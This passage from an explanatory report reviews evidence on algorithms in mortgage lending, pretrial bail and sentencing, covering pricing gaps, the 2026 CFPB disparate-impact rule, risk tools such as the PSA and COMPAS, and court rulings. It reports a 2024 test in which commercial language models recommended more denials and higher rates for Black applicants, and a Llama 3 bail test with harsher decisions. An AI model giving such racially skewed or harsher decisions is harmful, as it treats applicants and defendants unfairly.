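A lender can also approve a loan but charge too much for it. Bartlett, Morse and colleagues found a way to look for this in *Consumer Lending Discrimination in the Fintech Era*, a 2019 working paper. When Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac guarantee a loan, they take on most of the risk of default and charge the lender for it from a set price list. If the listed price is the same for two borrowers, the lender can't easily use the risk of default to justify charging one of them more.

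| Extra interest that Black and Hispanic borrowers paid | Buying a home | Refinancing |
|---|---|---|
| All lenders | 7.9 basis points | 3.6 |
| Algorithmic lenders | 5.3 | 2.0 |

A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point. Bartlett and colleagues put the total cost at $765 million a year. The figures for algorithmic lenders, which come from a summary of the research in *Black Loans Matter* (2020), are lower but not zero. An algorithm can produce such a gap without using race. For example, it could charge more to people who seem unlikely to compare offers, and those people may more often be Black or Hispanic.

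The method identifies price differences that default risk shouldn't explain, but it doesn't prove why they exist. A lender may still worry about having to buy the loan back. Borrowers can also pay more upfront for a lower rate, so their choices may explain part of a gap in rates. Bhutta and colleagues found much smaller unexplained gaps in 2018 and 2019, of 1 basis point for Black borrowers and 2 for Hispanic borrowers. Both groups also paid slightly more in upfront fees, so fees didn't offset these gaps.

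The two studies also differ on denials. *Minority Borrowers Pay More, Even under Algorithmic Lending*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that lenders who met applicants in person refused minority applicants about 6% more often than comparable applicants, while algorithmic lenders showed no difference. Bhutta and colleagues found that unexplained gaps were, if anything, larger at online lenders. Their study is better evidence on denials because it covers later years and accounts for credit scores, which Bartlett and colleagues' estimates of denials leave out. It gives little reason to expect that replacing loan officers with software would remove unexplained gaps.

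### Language models as underwriters

Researchers can test a language model for discrimination much more directly than they can test a lender, because they control everything in the application. *AI exhibits racial bias in mortgage underwriting decisions, researchers find* (2024) reports that researchers at Lehigh University gave leading commercial models loan applications that were identical except for the applicant's race. The models consistently recommended more denials and higher interest rates for Black applicants.

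Missing credit data cannot explain this result. But the result dates from 2024, and companies have since replaced those models, so a lender would have to repeat the test on any model it planned to use. The test also gave the models the applicant's race, which a lender could leave out. A more realistic version would omit race and check whether the model inferred it from a name or address.

### What a higher rate or a wrong denial costs

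Suppose the couple's $300,000 loan has a fixed rate of 6.75%. The monthly payment comes from the standard formula

payment = loan × *r* / (1 − (1 + *r*)^−360)

where *r* is the monthly rate, here 0.0675/12, and 360 is the number of payments. The table adds some of the gaps above and a much larger one for comparison.

| Rate | Monthly payment | Extra per month | Extra over 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
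| 6.75% | $1,946 | – | – |
| 2 basis points higher | $1,950 | $4 | About $1,400 |
| 7.9 basis points higher | $1,962 | $16 | About $5,700 |
| 1 percentage point higher | $2,149 | $203 | About $73,200 |

Someone who moves or refinances after a few years pays only part of the amount in the last column. Few people would notice an extra $4 or even $16 a month, which is one reason such gaps are hard to challenge individually. The total across many borrowers can still be large.

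A wrong denial usually costs more. If the couple then borrows from another lender at a rate one percentage point higher, they pay $203 more every month. If they instead wait a year and house prices rise by 3%, the same house costs them $11,250 more, and they miss a year of repayments that would have reduced their loan by about $3,200. If prices fall by 3%, waiting saves them $11,250 on the price, so a denial doesn't always leave people poorer, though they still lose the home they had chosen.

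### Disparate impact after July 2026

US law recognises two kinds of lending discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of race or another protected characteristic. Disparate impact means using a neutral rule that harms one group more than others without a good enough business reason.

If a lender keeps a minimum credit score of 620, which Fannie Mae no longer requires for DU loans, the rule would probably exclude a larger share of Black applicants than of white ones. In a disparate-impact case, the lender would have to justify the rule, for example by showing that it reduces defaults. Bhutta and colleagues question whether such rules are always justified when the government carries most of the risk. Disparate-impact claims are especially important for software that, like DU, doesn't use race.

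The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) bans discrimination in all kinds of lending. On 22 April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the rules under the act, published a final rule that removes disparate impact from those rules. According to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), this is the first time in nearly 50 years that the agency has denied that the act covers disparate impact. The agency received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. The agency argues that the act bans discrimination "on the basis of" race and other characteristics, and that this phrase doesn't refer to effects (KPMG, 2026).

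The rule took effect on 21 July. It also restricts special programmes that for-profit lenders offer to disadvantaged groups, and narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying, which matters in the loan officer's first conversation with the couple.

Two lawsuits challenge the CFPB's revised ECOA rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and others sued in Washington, DC, in May but didn't ask the court to suspend the rule while the case proceeds. Written arguments in that case run until 12 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB’s Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward* (2026). The National Urban League and a Massachusetts housing group filed the other suit in Massachusetts on 29 October, as Rouzer reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026). The rule was still in effect in November, according to The Legal 500's *Fair Lending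 Groups Challenge CFPB’s Regulation B Amendments* (2026), and a ruling in the Washington case is unlikely before the written arguments end.

In Mondaq's *The Future Of Fair Lending Under The CFPB's Regulation B Rule* (2026), the lawyer Dimitri Nionakis warns that mortgage lenders still face disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act and state laws, and advises them to keep auditing their lending. The Fair Housing Act covers home loans but not most car loans, so the rule leaves a larger gap in other lending. Federal oversight is also weaker. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) describes the rule as one of several steps by the Trump administration to cut back fair-lending supervision and enforcement.

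Even if the plaintiffs win, people refused a loan while the rule was in force may get nothing under ECOA. The act protects lenders that follow an official CFPB rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes the rule down. National Law Review's *ECOA’s Safe Harbor* argues that a court that revived disparate impact would therefore probably apply it only to future conduct, though it is unclear what a lender has to do to show good faith. If the lender with the 620 minimum turned the couple down in December 2026, their best chance of challenging the minimum's effect would probably be under the Fair Housing Act or state law.

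## Bail: release or detention before trial

A defendant who can't pay the bail a judge sets waits for trial in jail, and he can't choose another court the way a refused borrower can try another lender. *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes* (Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, 2018) cites federal figures from 2013 in which 34% of felony defendants stayed in jail because they couldn't pay.

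Courts mostly use algorithms to advise judges on bail, and the evidence on how well this works looks contradictory. In a simulation for New York City, an algorithm would have jailed up to 42% fewer people than judges did, with no increase in missed court dates or new crime. In a randomised trial in Wisconsin, giving judges an algorithm's advice changed some of their decisions but had no detectable effect on what happened afterwards.

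### A first hearing with the Public Safety Assessment

More than 40 US jurisdictions have adopted the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which researchers completed in 2013 with money from the foundation Arnold Ventures. Dane County, Wisconsin, ran the randomised trial of the PSA.

Suppose police there arrest a 24-year-old woman on a felony charge early on a Friday in 2018. (She is hypothetical, but Greiner, Halen and colleagues (2020) describe the procedure in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System*.)

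1. The jail books her before 8 a.m. Under a local rule, her first hearing is on Monday, so she spends the weekend in jail whatever the judge decides.
2. Staff enter nine factors, which cover her age, her current charge and her criminal record. They don't have to interview her, and the PSA doesn't use race or gender.
3. The PSA turns these into three outputs. One is a score from 1 to 6 for the risk that she misses a court date, and another is a score from 1 to 6 for the risk of a new crime. The third is a yes-or-no flag for a higher risk of violent crime.
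4. The county's Decision Making Framework combines the outputs with local policy, state law and the county's resources. It recommends a level of supervision and either cash bail or a signature bond, which means she pays nothing to go home.
5. On Monday the judge, whom Dane County calls a commissioner, gets a printout with the scores and the recommendation. The prosecutor and the defence lawyer can see it too. The judge then chooses a signature bond or an amount of cash bail, and can add conditions such as drug tests.

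The PSA only produces scores. Each county sets the threshold for turning them into a recommendation. The woman would get the same scores in any county, but one county's framework could recommend cash bail while another's recommends release with regular check-ins.

The PSA would not have counted the unconfirmed address of the Kentucky man with 13 points against him, or his job in his favour. The printout in Dane County also lists the record the scores are based on, so a defence lawyer can point out a mistake before the judge decides.

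Wisconsin has no bail bondsmen, who in other states post bail for a fee, so the woman would have to deposit the full amount of cash bail herself. Ben-Michael and colleagues note that some people given cash bail pay it and go home, while others get a signature bond but stay in jail because immigration officials have asked the jail to hold them.

### Release without a judge

Under Kentucky's administrative release, people who pass the first screening go home without seeing a judge, while a judge decides for everyone else.

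This limits the harm when the screening wrongly fails someone because of an error in his record. He loses some hours or days, and a judge may then correct the mistake. But nobody checks when the screening wrongly passes someone. A county that worries more about needless detention than about new arrests might reasonably accept that.

Wisconsin also lets some people leave without seeing a judge. Those arrested for a misdemeanour can go home before their first hearing if they pay the amount listed in the statewide bond schedule. People who can't afford it have to wait in custody, even if they were arrested for the same offence.

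### The New York simulation

The best-known evidence for algorithmic bail comes from *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), in which Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues trained a machine learning model on past cases from New York City. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that following the model could have cut either crime, which the researchers measured mainly by missed court dates, by up to 24.7% or the number of people in jail by up to 41.9%. It could have reduced racial disparities at the same time.

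Most of the gain comes from ranking defendants by risk more accurately. Judges released defendants with a 75% risk nearly as often as those with a 48% risk. Suppose a lenient judge jails 20 of every 100 defendants and a strict one jails 30. If both ranked risk well, the strict judge's ten additional people would be the ten next riskiest. In New York, strict judges instead jailed additional people from across the whole range of risk, including some who would very probably have returned to court.

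Judges also seem to have given the current charge too much weight. They tended to release high-risk people who faced a minor charge, and to treat low-risk people as dangerous when the charge was serious. A model trained only to imitate the judges did better than they did. Such a model learns a judge's usual habits but not her occasional departures from them, which suggests that inconsistency caused a good part of the errors.

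No judge in New York used this model, so the simulation shows what would happen if a court always followed it. The researchers also had to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. Ashesh Rambachan reanalysed the same data with weaker assumptions about what judges were trying to achieve. He estimated that at least 20% of judges made systematic mistakes in predicting risk. Replacing the judges' decisions only where they made such mistakes improved the results. The effect of replacing all their decisions was unclear and depended on how much weight policymakers gave each kind of error.

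### What a recommendation changed in Kentucky

In June 2011, Kentucky began recommending no money bail for defendants with low or moderate scores. The scoring formula stayed the same, so Albright could estimate the effect of the recommendation alone. The legislature was asking for a big change, since about 90% of cases scored low or moderate but judges had been releasing only 32% of defendants without money bail. To match existing practice, the recommendation would have had to cover only scores below 4 instead of below 14.

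The clearest evidence comes from comparing people on either side of that threshold, such as the man with 13 points and someone with 14, because they posed almost the same risk.

| People just below 14 points, compared with people at 14 | Additional chance of release without money bail |
|---|---|
| Before June 2011 (a "moderate" label instead of "high") | 6.5 percentage points |
| After June 2011 (the same labels, plus a recommendation for "moderate") | 12.7 percentage points |
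| Difference | 6.2 percentage points |

Not all of the 6.2 points need come from the recommendation. Before June, officers left the risk level out of about 20% of calls, so some judges were also hearing the label for the first time. Let L be the effect of hearing "moderate" instead of "high". Then:

effect of the recommendation = 6.2 − 0.20 × L

Albright calculates that L is at most 8.1 percentage points, which puts the effect of the recommendation between 4.6 and 6.2 percentage points. Only 16% of people with a risk score of 14 avoided money bail, so this is a relative increase of 30% to 40%. The paper also gives a figure of 50%, which covers all low and moderate cases and includes the effect of newly hearing the label.

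For someone with 13 points, the chance of avoiding money bail rose by more than half, from 18% to about 28%. But about seven in ten people with that score still faced money bail or detention, even though the state now recommended against it.

The recommendation also changed decisions about people who were obviously low-risk. Among defendants with a misdemeanour charge and no points, release without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%. The judges already knew that these people had clean records, so it is very unlikely that the recommendation worked by giving them new information.

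Albright suggests that recommendations to release worked by shifting blame, since a judge who followed one could point to the legislature if the defendant committed a crime. In New York City, where the state had limited judges' choices, some judges said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. By the same reasoning, a recommendation to detain would make release riskier for the judge than no recommendation.

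Some similar evidence comes from immigration detention. David Hausman found in 2024 that release rates at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement fell by half after the agency removed release recommendations from its risk tool. But the agency changed the tool's predictions at the same time, so removing the recommendations may not explain the whole fall.

Albright studied judges' decisions, not what defendants did afterward. According to Sloan and colleagues, Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) found that missed court dates and pretrial crime increased after Kentucky's changes. Releasing more people usually leads to some additional missed dates, so the increases alone don't mean the policy failed. But Kentucky didn't get the improvement without drawbacks that the New York simulation predicted.

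### Judges who override the algorithm

In the mid-Atlantic city that Angelova and colleagues studied, 90% of judges did worse than the city's risk tool when they overrode it. On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests among people released by 2.4 percentage points, at the same release rate.

Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than if they had chosen at random which recommendations to reject. Angelova and colleagues kept the 90% figure in the published version (*Review of Economic Studies*, 2025).

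About six of the 62 judges did better than the algorithm. They were similar to their colleagues in politics, demographics and years of experience, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They overrode the tool about as often as the other judges did, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They seem to have differed in how they used facts that the tool didn't have.

| | Judges who did better than the algorithm | Judges who did worse |
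|---|---|---|
| Factors they said mattered more to them | Mental health, drug use, ability to pay | Demographic factors such as race |
| Conditions they used more | Treatment or counselling | Money bail |
| An out-of-state address | Gave it less weight | Gave it too much weight |
| After a released defendant in another case was arrested for serious violence | Reacted less | Jailed more low-risk people |

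The mistake in the last row is especially unfair because a low-risk defendant could go to jail for something a stranger did. Judges who detained more people after such an event didn't get better results among those they released.

The city could let only the best judges override the tool. To identify them, it would need years of results for each judge, because their backgrounds wouldn't be enough. Training might be more practical. Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching judges to consider whether a defendant can afford the bail they set.

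### The Dane County trial

In Dane County, the judge saw the printout in a randomly chosen half of cases from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Researchers then followed each person for two years. Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024) report the final results in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*.

The printout moved decisions only modestly towards its recommendations. The change was fairly clear among people who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime.

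| Decision for people who scored 5 | With the printout | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 45% | 58% |
| Cash bail of $500 or less | 30% | 19% |
| Higher cash bail | 25% | 23% |

Across all cases, 28% of people in the printout group and 27% of those in the other group committed a new crime before their case ended, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The trial also found no significant difference in violent crime, missed hearings, days in jail or racial fairness.

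Danser and colleagues offer two explanations as their best guesses. The first is that the PSA didn't predict risk well in Dane County. People with high scores for risk of missing court missed it only slightly more often than people with low scores, so moving cash bail towards the high scorers couldn't achieve much.

The second is that cash bail hardly affects behaviour. The researchers estimate that only about 5% of people would behave badly with a signature bond but not with cash bail. The other 95% would behave the same way in both cases. Among 1,000 people who scored 5, the printout would move about 130 from a signature bond to cash bail. If 5% of those responded, the change would prevent misconduct by six or seven people, and the other 123 or so would face cash bail with no effect on their behaviour.

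The printout made cash bail more likely for people with high scores and less likely for people with low ones. These effects may have cancelled out, which could explain why the number of jail days didn't change. Someone with a low score may still have gone home sooner because of the printout.

The printout may also have made decisions more consistent. In cases from the trial's first year, Greiner and colleagues found clearly less variation in the type and amount of bail when the judge had the printout. That could mean outcomes depended less on the judge's mood, or that judges took less account of individual circumstances.

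### The algorithm alone, and a language model

Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the algorithm alone would have required more needless cash bail than the judge did, but they used interim data. Their 1,891 cases are about 40% of those in the full trial, and they present the results as an illustration of their method.

How much this matters depends on how bad needless cash bail is. For violent crime, the judge did better even if needless bail is only about a third as bad as releasing someone who commits a violent offence. For missed court dates, the evidence clearly favoured the judge only if needless bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed date. Below that ratio, it was unclear which was better, and the algorithm was never clearly better than the judge.

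They also tested Llama 3, a language model from Meta. They prompted it to act as a Dane County judge, gave it 12 facts about the defendant that the PSA uses, and asked for a decision and an explanation. Llama 3's decisions were also harsher than the judge's, and it made more errors overall.

Llama 3 came out in 2024, and a newer model might do better. But the published prompt called for cash bail if the risks were "too high" without defining that threshold or including how often released defendants in the county miss court, so any model would have had to guess. Llama 3 also lacked the police affidavit and the lawyers' arguments, which the judge had. A better model could use the same 12 facts more sensibly, but those facts would not show that a defendant had just entered drug treatment.

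### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Algorithm | Comparison | Release rates equal? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York simulation | Machine learning model trained on local cases | Algorithm alone and judges | Yes, for the estimated fall in crime | Algorithm did better |
| Angelova and colleagues | The city's own risk tool | Algorithm alone and judges who can override it | Yes | 90% of judges did worse |
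| Ben-Michael and colleagues | PSA with the county's framework | Algorithm alone and a judge | No | Algorithm did worse |
| Danser and colleagues | PSA with the county's framework | Judges with and without the printout | No | No detectable change in outcomes |

The fourth column probably explains much of the conflict between the second and third rows. In the Dane County cases where the judge worked without the printout, the algorithm recommended cash bail for 36% of people, but the judge required it from 25%. An algorithm that ranked people exactly as well as the judge would still have made more false positives at the 36% rate.

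The interim result therefore mainly shows that the county's threshold was too harsh, at least for anyone who thinks needless bail is a serious harm. A fairer test of the scores would raise the threshold until the algorithm also recommended cash bail for 25%, and compare the errors. The algorithm might still do worse, because the final report found that the scores predicted poorly in Dane County.

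A model trained on a city's own records can pick up local patterns. The PSA uses the same few factors and weights everywhere, which makes it cheaper and easier to check, but probably less accurate in some places. So a good result for one tool is weak evidence that another will work well.

The courts also differed. Dane County judges gave signature bonds to about 75% of people even without the printout, while Kentucky judges released only 32% without money bail before June 2011, so Kentucky had more room for change. Kentucky judges also decided in a few minutes by phone, so a single word from the officer made up a larger part of what they knew.

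Advice that only recommends release should have a different effect from advice that sometimes recommends against it. Kentucky made no recommendation for people with high scores. Travis County, Texas, apparently did something similar, since Sloan and colleagues describe officers giving judges recommendations to release. Both places released more people. Dane County's framework recommended cash bail for some people and release for others, so it had a larger effect on who had to pay bail than on how many people were in jail.

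### Releasing more people

Travis County introduced its first research-based risk score on 14 January 2013, without announcing the date. Sloan and colleagues compared people booked just before and just after the score was introduced. Release without money bail rose by 4.5% to 7.5%, and detention for more than two days fell by 7% to 10%. Poor defendants seem to have benefited most from the change.

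Violent crime by people awaiting trial didn't meaningfully increase. Non-violent crime may have risen slightly, but that result depended on the method. The study can't separate the effect of the score from that of the officers' recommendations, because judges received them together.

MDRC's *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment* reports similar results from Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, which switched to the PSA from another tool in 2014 and changed its bail policies at the same time. More defendants were released on a written promise to appear or an unsecured bond. There was no sign that defendants missed more court dates or faced more new charges, even though a larger share of them had felony charges than before.

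Most of the change in release conditions happened at a step before staff had finished the PSA report. MDRC concludes that the information in the report can have had only a small effect on judges. The new policies probably caused most of the change, so a county that adopted the tool but kept its old policies might see very little effect.

The reform had no effect on racial disparities in Mecklenburg County. MDRC found no evidence of racial disparity in how judges set release conditions, but the PSA rated Black defendants high-risk more often than other defendants. A county that automatically detained everyone with a high score would therefore jail a larger share of its Black defendants than of its other defendants.

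### What detention does to a person

The harm from a wrong detention outlasts the time in jail. Sloan and colleagues cite five studies which found that detention before trial makes a conviction more likely. One of them, by Dobbie, Goldin and Yang (2018), made use of the fact that some defendants are assigned a stricter judge by chance, so the result is unlikely to arise simply because detained defendants were more often guilty.

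Guilty pleas are a likely reason that detention before trial leads to more convictions. Someone in jail on a minor charge may be able to go home sooner by pleading guilty than by waiting for a trial, whether or not he committed the crime. In Mecklenburg County, guilty pleas and convictions fell when more people were free before trial, and MDRC suggests that this was because defendants had less reason to plead guilty to get out of jail.

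Detention also causes people to lose jobs. Sloan and colleagues report that less detention is associated with steadier work and less separation from family. A court has to weigh these losses against the offences outside jail that detention prevents while it lasts. The results from Travis and Mecklenburg counties suggest that releasing moderately more people adds few violent crimes, but neither county tested releasing nearly everyone.

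A conviction can then raise the person's next risk score. In Kentucky's table, a first misdemeanour conviction added two points, enough to raise a person's score after a later arrest from 12 to 14, which was rated "high". If a man pleaded guilty only because he couldn't pay his bail, the table would count his poverty as evidence of risk. The PSA also uses past convictions, so it could have the same problem.

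These harms should affect where a court sets its threshold. The county that treats a false negative as four times as bad as a false positive should jail anyone whose risk is at least 20%. Suppose the county counted only days in jail as the harm of a false positive, and that including lost jobs and extra convictions doubles that harm. A false negative is then only twice as bad as a false positive, and the threshold rises to 1 / (1 + 2), or about 33%. Among the 1,000 defendants in the earlier example, the 300 with a 30% risk would be released, including 210 who would have had no new arrest.

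## Sentencing and the time served after it

A bail judge mostly has to predict what a defendant will do over the next few months. A sentencing judge also has to decide how much punishment a crime deserves, which no risk score measures. Even so, by 2019 courts in 28 US states used risk scores at sentencing, as did courts in some counties of at least seven more, according to *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019). In the larger studies of sentencing tools that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite, predictive accuracy, measured by AUC, ranged from 0.57, barely better than chance, to 0.75.

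### Eric Loomis's sentence

The best-known ruling on these scores is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors had charged Loomis with five offences over a drive-by shooting. He said he had only driven the car afterwards, and pleaded guilty to two of the less serious charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. The prosecution dropped the other three but had them "read in", so the judge could consider them when sentencing him.

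The judge also had a presentence report, a background file on the defendant, with a COMPAS assessment attached. The assessment rated Loomis high risk for pretrial misconduct, for reoffending and for violent reoffending. The report warned that the scores weren't meant to determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, but the prosecutor told the judge to use them.

The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime and because Loomis's history, his record under earlier supervision, and the risk tools suggested he was "extremely high risk to re-offend". He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison followed by five years of supervision. The maximum was seventeen and a half years.

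Loomis argued on three grounds that using the score had violated his right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of a fair procedure. The court rejected all three.

| Loomis's claim | The court's answer |
|---|---|
| He couldn't check the score, because the formula was a trade secret | He could check the answers about his record and argue that the score was wrong |
| The score described a group of people, not him | A judge who weighs it with other factors still gives an individual sentence |
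| The score took his gender into account | This makes the score more accurate, and he hadn't shown that the judge relied on gender |

The first answer is the weakest. Loomis's report listed 21 questions and answers about his record, but COMPAS has access to 136 inputs, according to Stevenson and Doleac, so he may not have seen everything that went into his score. He also couldn't tell which answers mattered. If the report had counted 12 arrests when he had 11, he could have pointed out the mistake, but he couldn't have known whether it changed his score.

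### What the court allowed

The Supreme Court of Wisconsin held that judges may consider a COMPAS score, but may not use it

1. to decide whether someone goes to prison,
2. to decide how severe the sentence is, or
3. as the determinative factor in whether someone can live safely under supervision in the community.

Judges also have to explain which other factors independently support the sentence. And every presentence report that contains a COMPAS score has to carry a written warning that

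- the company keeps its weighting of the factors secret,
- the scores identify high-risk groups and not high-risk individuals,
- some studies suggest that COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk (ProPublica's figures on false positives were among them),
- nobody had yet validated the tool on people in Wisconsin, and such tools need constant checking as populations change, and
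- the tool was meant for the corrections department, not for sentencing.

The court's limits are hard to reconcile. A score isn't supposed to decide whether someone goes to prison. The court said a judge may use a low score to keep someone out of prison who would otherwise go there, and may consider a high one when deciding whether supervision would be safe. But a judge who decides that supervision isn't safe will usually send the person to prison, so the score has influenced that decision too.

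Chief Justice Roggensack tried to clarify the rule in a separate opinion, writing that judges may "consider" the score but may not "rely" on it. The distinction makes sense in principle, but a court still needs a way to tell whether a judge considered the score or relied on it.

### Could an appeal court catch a breach?

Suppose two judges each sentence a man like Loomis to six years. The first was leaning towards probation until she saw the score, while the second had decided on prison before he opened the report. In court, both cite the crime, the man's record and the score, so the transcripts are the same even though only the first judge broke the rule.

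An appeal court has little to go on besides what the judge said. In Wisconsin, the defendant has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that the judge relied on something improper. Loomis could point out that the judge had named the risk tools among his reasons for ruling out probation. But at a later hearing the judge said that the sentence "would have been exactly the same" without COMPAS. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin accepted this and concluded that he had given the score little or no weight.

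The judge may have been right. The read-in shooting charges and the failures on supervision could easily explain a six-year sentence, and Loomis's lawyer said he wouldn't have challenged the same sentence if nobody had mentioned COMPAS. But the judge was defending a decision he had already made, and people often misjudge how much one piece of information influenced them. If a statement like his is enough to uphold a sentence, a defendant can win only when the judge admits that the score changed the sentence, and judges who have read the ruling will know not to admit it.

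The duty to give other reasons constrains judges a bit more. If a judge sent a first offender to prison for a minor theft because of a high score, she would struggle to justify the sentence on other grounds. An appeal court could therefore probably catch a breach where everything except the score favors leniency. It has almost no chance of catching one in borderline cases, where a score is most likely to change the sentence.

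Justice Abrahamson wanted judges to discuss the tool's relevance, strengths and weaknesses on the record. This would give an appeal court more to review, though a judge can describe a tool's weaknesses well and still defer to it. She also complained that the court didn't understand COMPAS. The lawyers could say little about how it worked, and her colleagues had refused to accept a brief from Northpointe, the company that made it.

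A better test would have judges write down a provisional sentence before they see the score. A judge who wrote "probation" and then imposed six years would have to explain what changed her mind. Judges might resist this, and some would write down a harsh sentence to be safe, but it would produce evidence that doesn't depend on a judge's memory.

Loomis petitioned the US Supreme Court to hear the case, objecting to the formula's secrecy and its use of gender and race (SCOTUSblog, *Loomis v. Wisconsin*). The justices declined in June 2017.

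### Ewert and the duty to check the tool

Two years after Loomis lost, Jeffrey Ewert, a Canadian prisoner, won a case about risk scores on different grounds. Ewert is Métis, a member of one of Canada's Indigenous peoples, and had spent more than 30 years in federal prisons. In the Supreme Court of Canada's *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), he challenged five tools that the prison service used to assess psychopathy and the risk of reoffending. Their developers had built and tested them mostly on people who weren't Indigenous. Matychuk's *Eighteen Years of Inmate Litigation Culminates with Some Success* explains that the results could affect his security level, his parole hearings and whether he could leave prison for a day with an escort.

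Canadian law requires the prison service to take "all reasonable steps" to make sure the information it uses about offenders is accurate. Seven of the nine judges held that this covers test results, and that the service had broken the law. It had known for years that the tools might be culturally biased, but it kept using them without doing the research it could have done. The other two judges thought the duty covered facts such as a prisoner's age and criminal record. On their reading, the service only had to record the test scores correctly.

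Yellowhead Institute's *Ewert v. Canada* recounts that the service closed Ewert's complaint in 2005 and told him it would review the tools. Courts relied on that promise when they dismissed an earlier case of his in 2007, but the service never finished the research.

Wisconsin hadn't validated COMPAS on its own population either, but its court dealt with this by warning the judge. That doesn't help much, because a judge who reads that nobody has tested the tool in Wisconsin can only guess how far to discount the score. The Canadian ruling makes validation the responsibility of the agency, which can do the study. A breach is also much easier to prove, because a court has to decide only whether the service took reasonable steps to check the tools, not how a score affected a judge's thinking.

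The Supreme Court of Canada rejected Ewert's constitutional claims because he had no evidence that the tools overestimated the risk of Indigenous prisoners. Such evidence would have had to come from the kind of research that the service hadn't done. He won only a declaration that the service had broken the law, which didn't by itself lower his security level or get him parole. The service's duty comes from a Canadian statute, so a prisoner elsewhere would need a similar law to make the same argument.

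### A written algorithm that stopped being binding

COMPAS was advisory from the start, at least officially. The US federal sentencing guidelines began as binding rules in 1987 and became advisory in 2005, so they show what happens when judges gain the power to depart from an algorithm whose formula hasn't changed.

The guidelines are written rules that lead to a cell in a table with 43 rows for the seriousness of the offence and six columns for criminal history. Suppose a man with no earlier convictions uses a note to rob a bank of $50,000 and pleads guilty early.

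| Step | Levels |
|---|---|
| Robbery | 20 |
| He robbed a bank | +2 |
| The loss was $50,000 | +1 |
| He accepted responsibility and pleaded guilty early | −3 |
| Offence level | 20 |

His record puts him in category I, the lowest, where level 20 carries a range of 33 to 41 months. The range is narrow because Congress generally limited the top to 25% above the bottom, and 33 × 1.25 is about 41. With the worst record, category VI, he would face 70 to 87 months for the same robbery.

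If the judge finds that he also tied up a cashier, that adds two levels and raises the range to 41–51 months. The judge only has to think this more likely than not, and no jury has to agree.

Findings like this led to *United States v. Booker* (2005). A jury had convicted Freddie Booker of a crack cocaine offence on evidence that supported a range of 210 to 262 months. The judge found that he had also dealt in much more of the drug and had obstructed justice, which raised the range to 360 months to life. He got 30 years. The US Supreme Court held that the binding guidelines violated the right to a jury trial because they let facts that no jury had found raise the maximum sentence. A different majority of the justices remedied this by making the guidelines advisory. Judges must still calculate the range and consider it, but they can sentence outside it if they give reasons, and appeal courts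 review whether the sentence is reasonable.

The guidelines kept much of their influence. The US Sentencing Commission, which writes them, concluded in its 2012 report on *Booker* that average sentences for drug, firearms and immigration offences still closely followed changes in the recommended range. The link weakened for fraud and child pornography, where many judges thought the guidelines too harsh.

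After *Booker*, a defendant's sentence depended more on which judge heard the case. Crystal Yang (2014), in *Have Interjudge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?*, compared judges in the same courthouse, where cases are assigned more or less at random. A defendant whose judge was one standard deviation harsher than average got about three more months in prison before *Booker*, and about six more after *Booker* and the rulings that followed it.

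Researchers disagree about whether racial disparity in sentencing increased. The Commission reported in 2012 that Black men's sentences were 5.5% longer than those of comparable white men in 2003 and 2004, and 19.5% longer from late 2007 to 2011. Ulmer, Light and Kramer (2011), in *Racial Disparity in the Wake of the Booker/Fanfan Decision*, objected to an earlier version of this analysis, partly because 2003 and 2004 were unusual years in which Congress had tightened the rules. They found little sign that the disparity had increased from its level before 2003.

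Sonja Starr and Marit Rehavi (2013), in *Mandatory Sentencing and Racial Disparity*, objected that the Commission compared people with the same recommended range, which prosecutors influence when they choose the charges. They instead followed people from arrest onwards and found no evidence that *Booker* had widened the racial gap in sentences. They traced much of that gap to prosecutors, who more often charged Black defendants with crimes that carry a mandatory minimum. Yang (2015), in *Free at Last?*, did find an increase after *Booker*, of almost two months in prison for Black defendants relative to white ones. There is fairly strong evidence that advisory guidelines produce more variation between judges, but it is still unclear whether they made racial disparities worse.

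The Commission simplified the procedure from 1 November 2025. Judges used to follow three steps: calculate the range, consider a list of official grounds for departing from it, and weigh the general aims of sentencing that Congress set out. The Commission removed nearly all of the second step because judges had come to rely mainly on the third.

The comparison with a risk score is limited because the range of 33 to 41 months is the Commission's view of what a robbery with those features deserves, not a prediction. Nobody can test it for calibration or count its false positives. A judge who gives the bank robber 24 months may have a different view of punishment without having made a factual mistake. If a judge ignores a risk score, later arrests can at least give some evidence of whether the judge was right.

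### Virginia's tick box

Virginia added a risk score to its sentencing guidelines. Its legislature had abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent crime in 1994, and needed to free up prison beds. *Assessing Risk* describes the plan to divert the lowest-risk 25% of drug and property offenders from jail or prison. Virginia began using the score statewide in July 2002.

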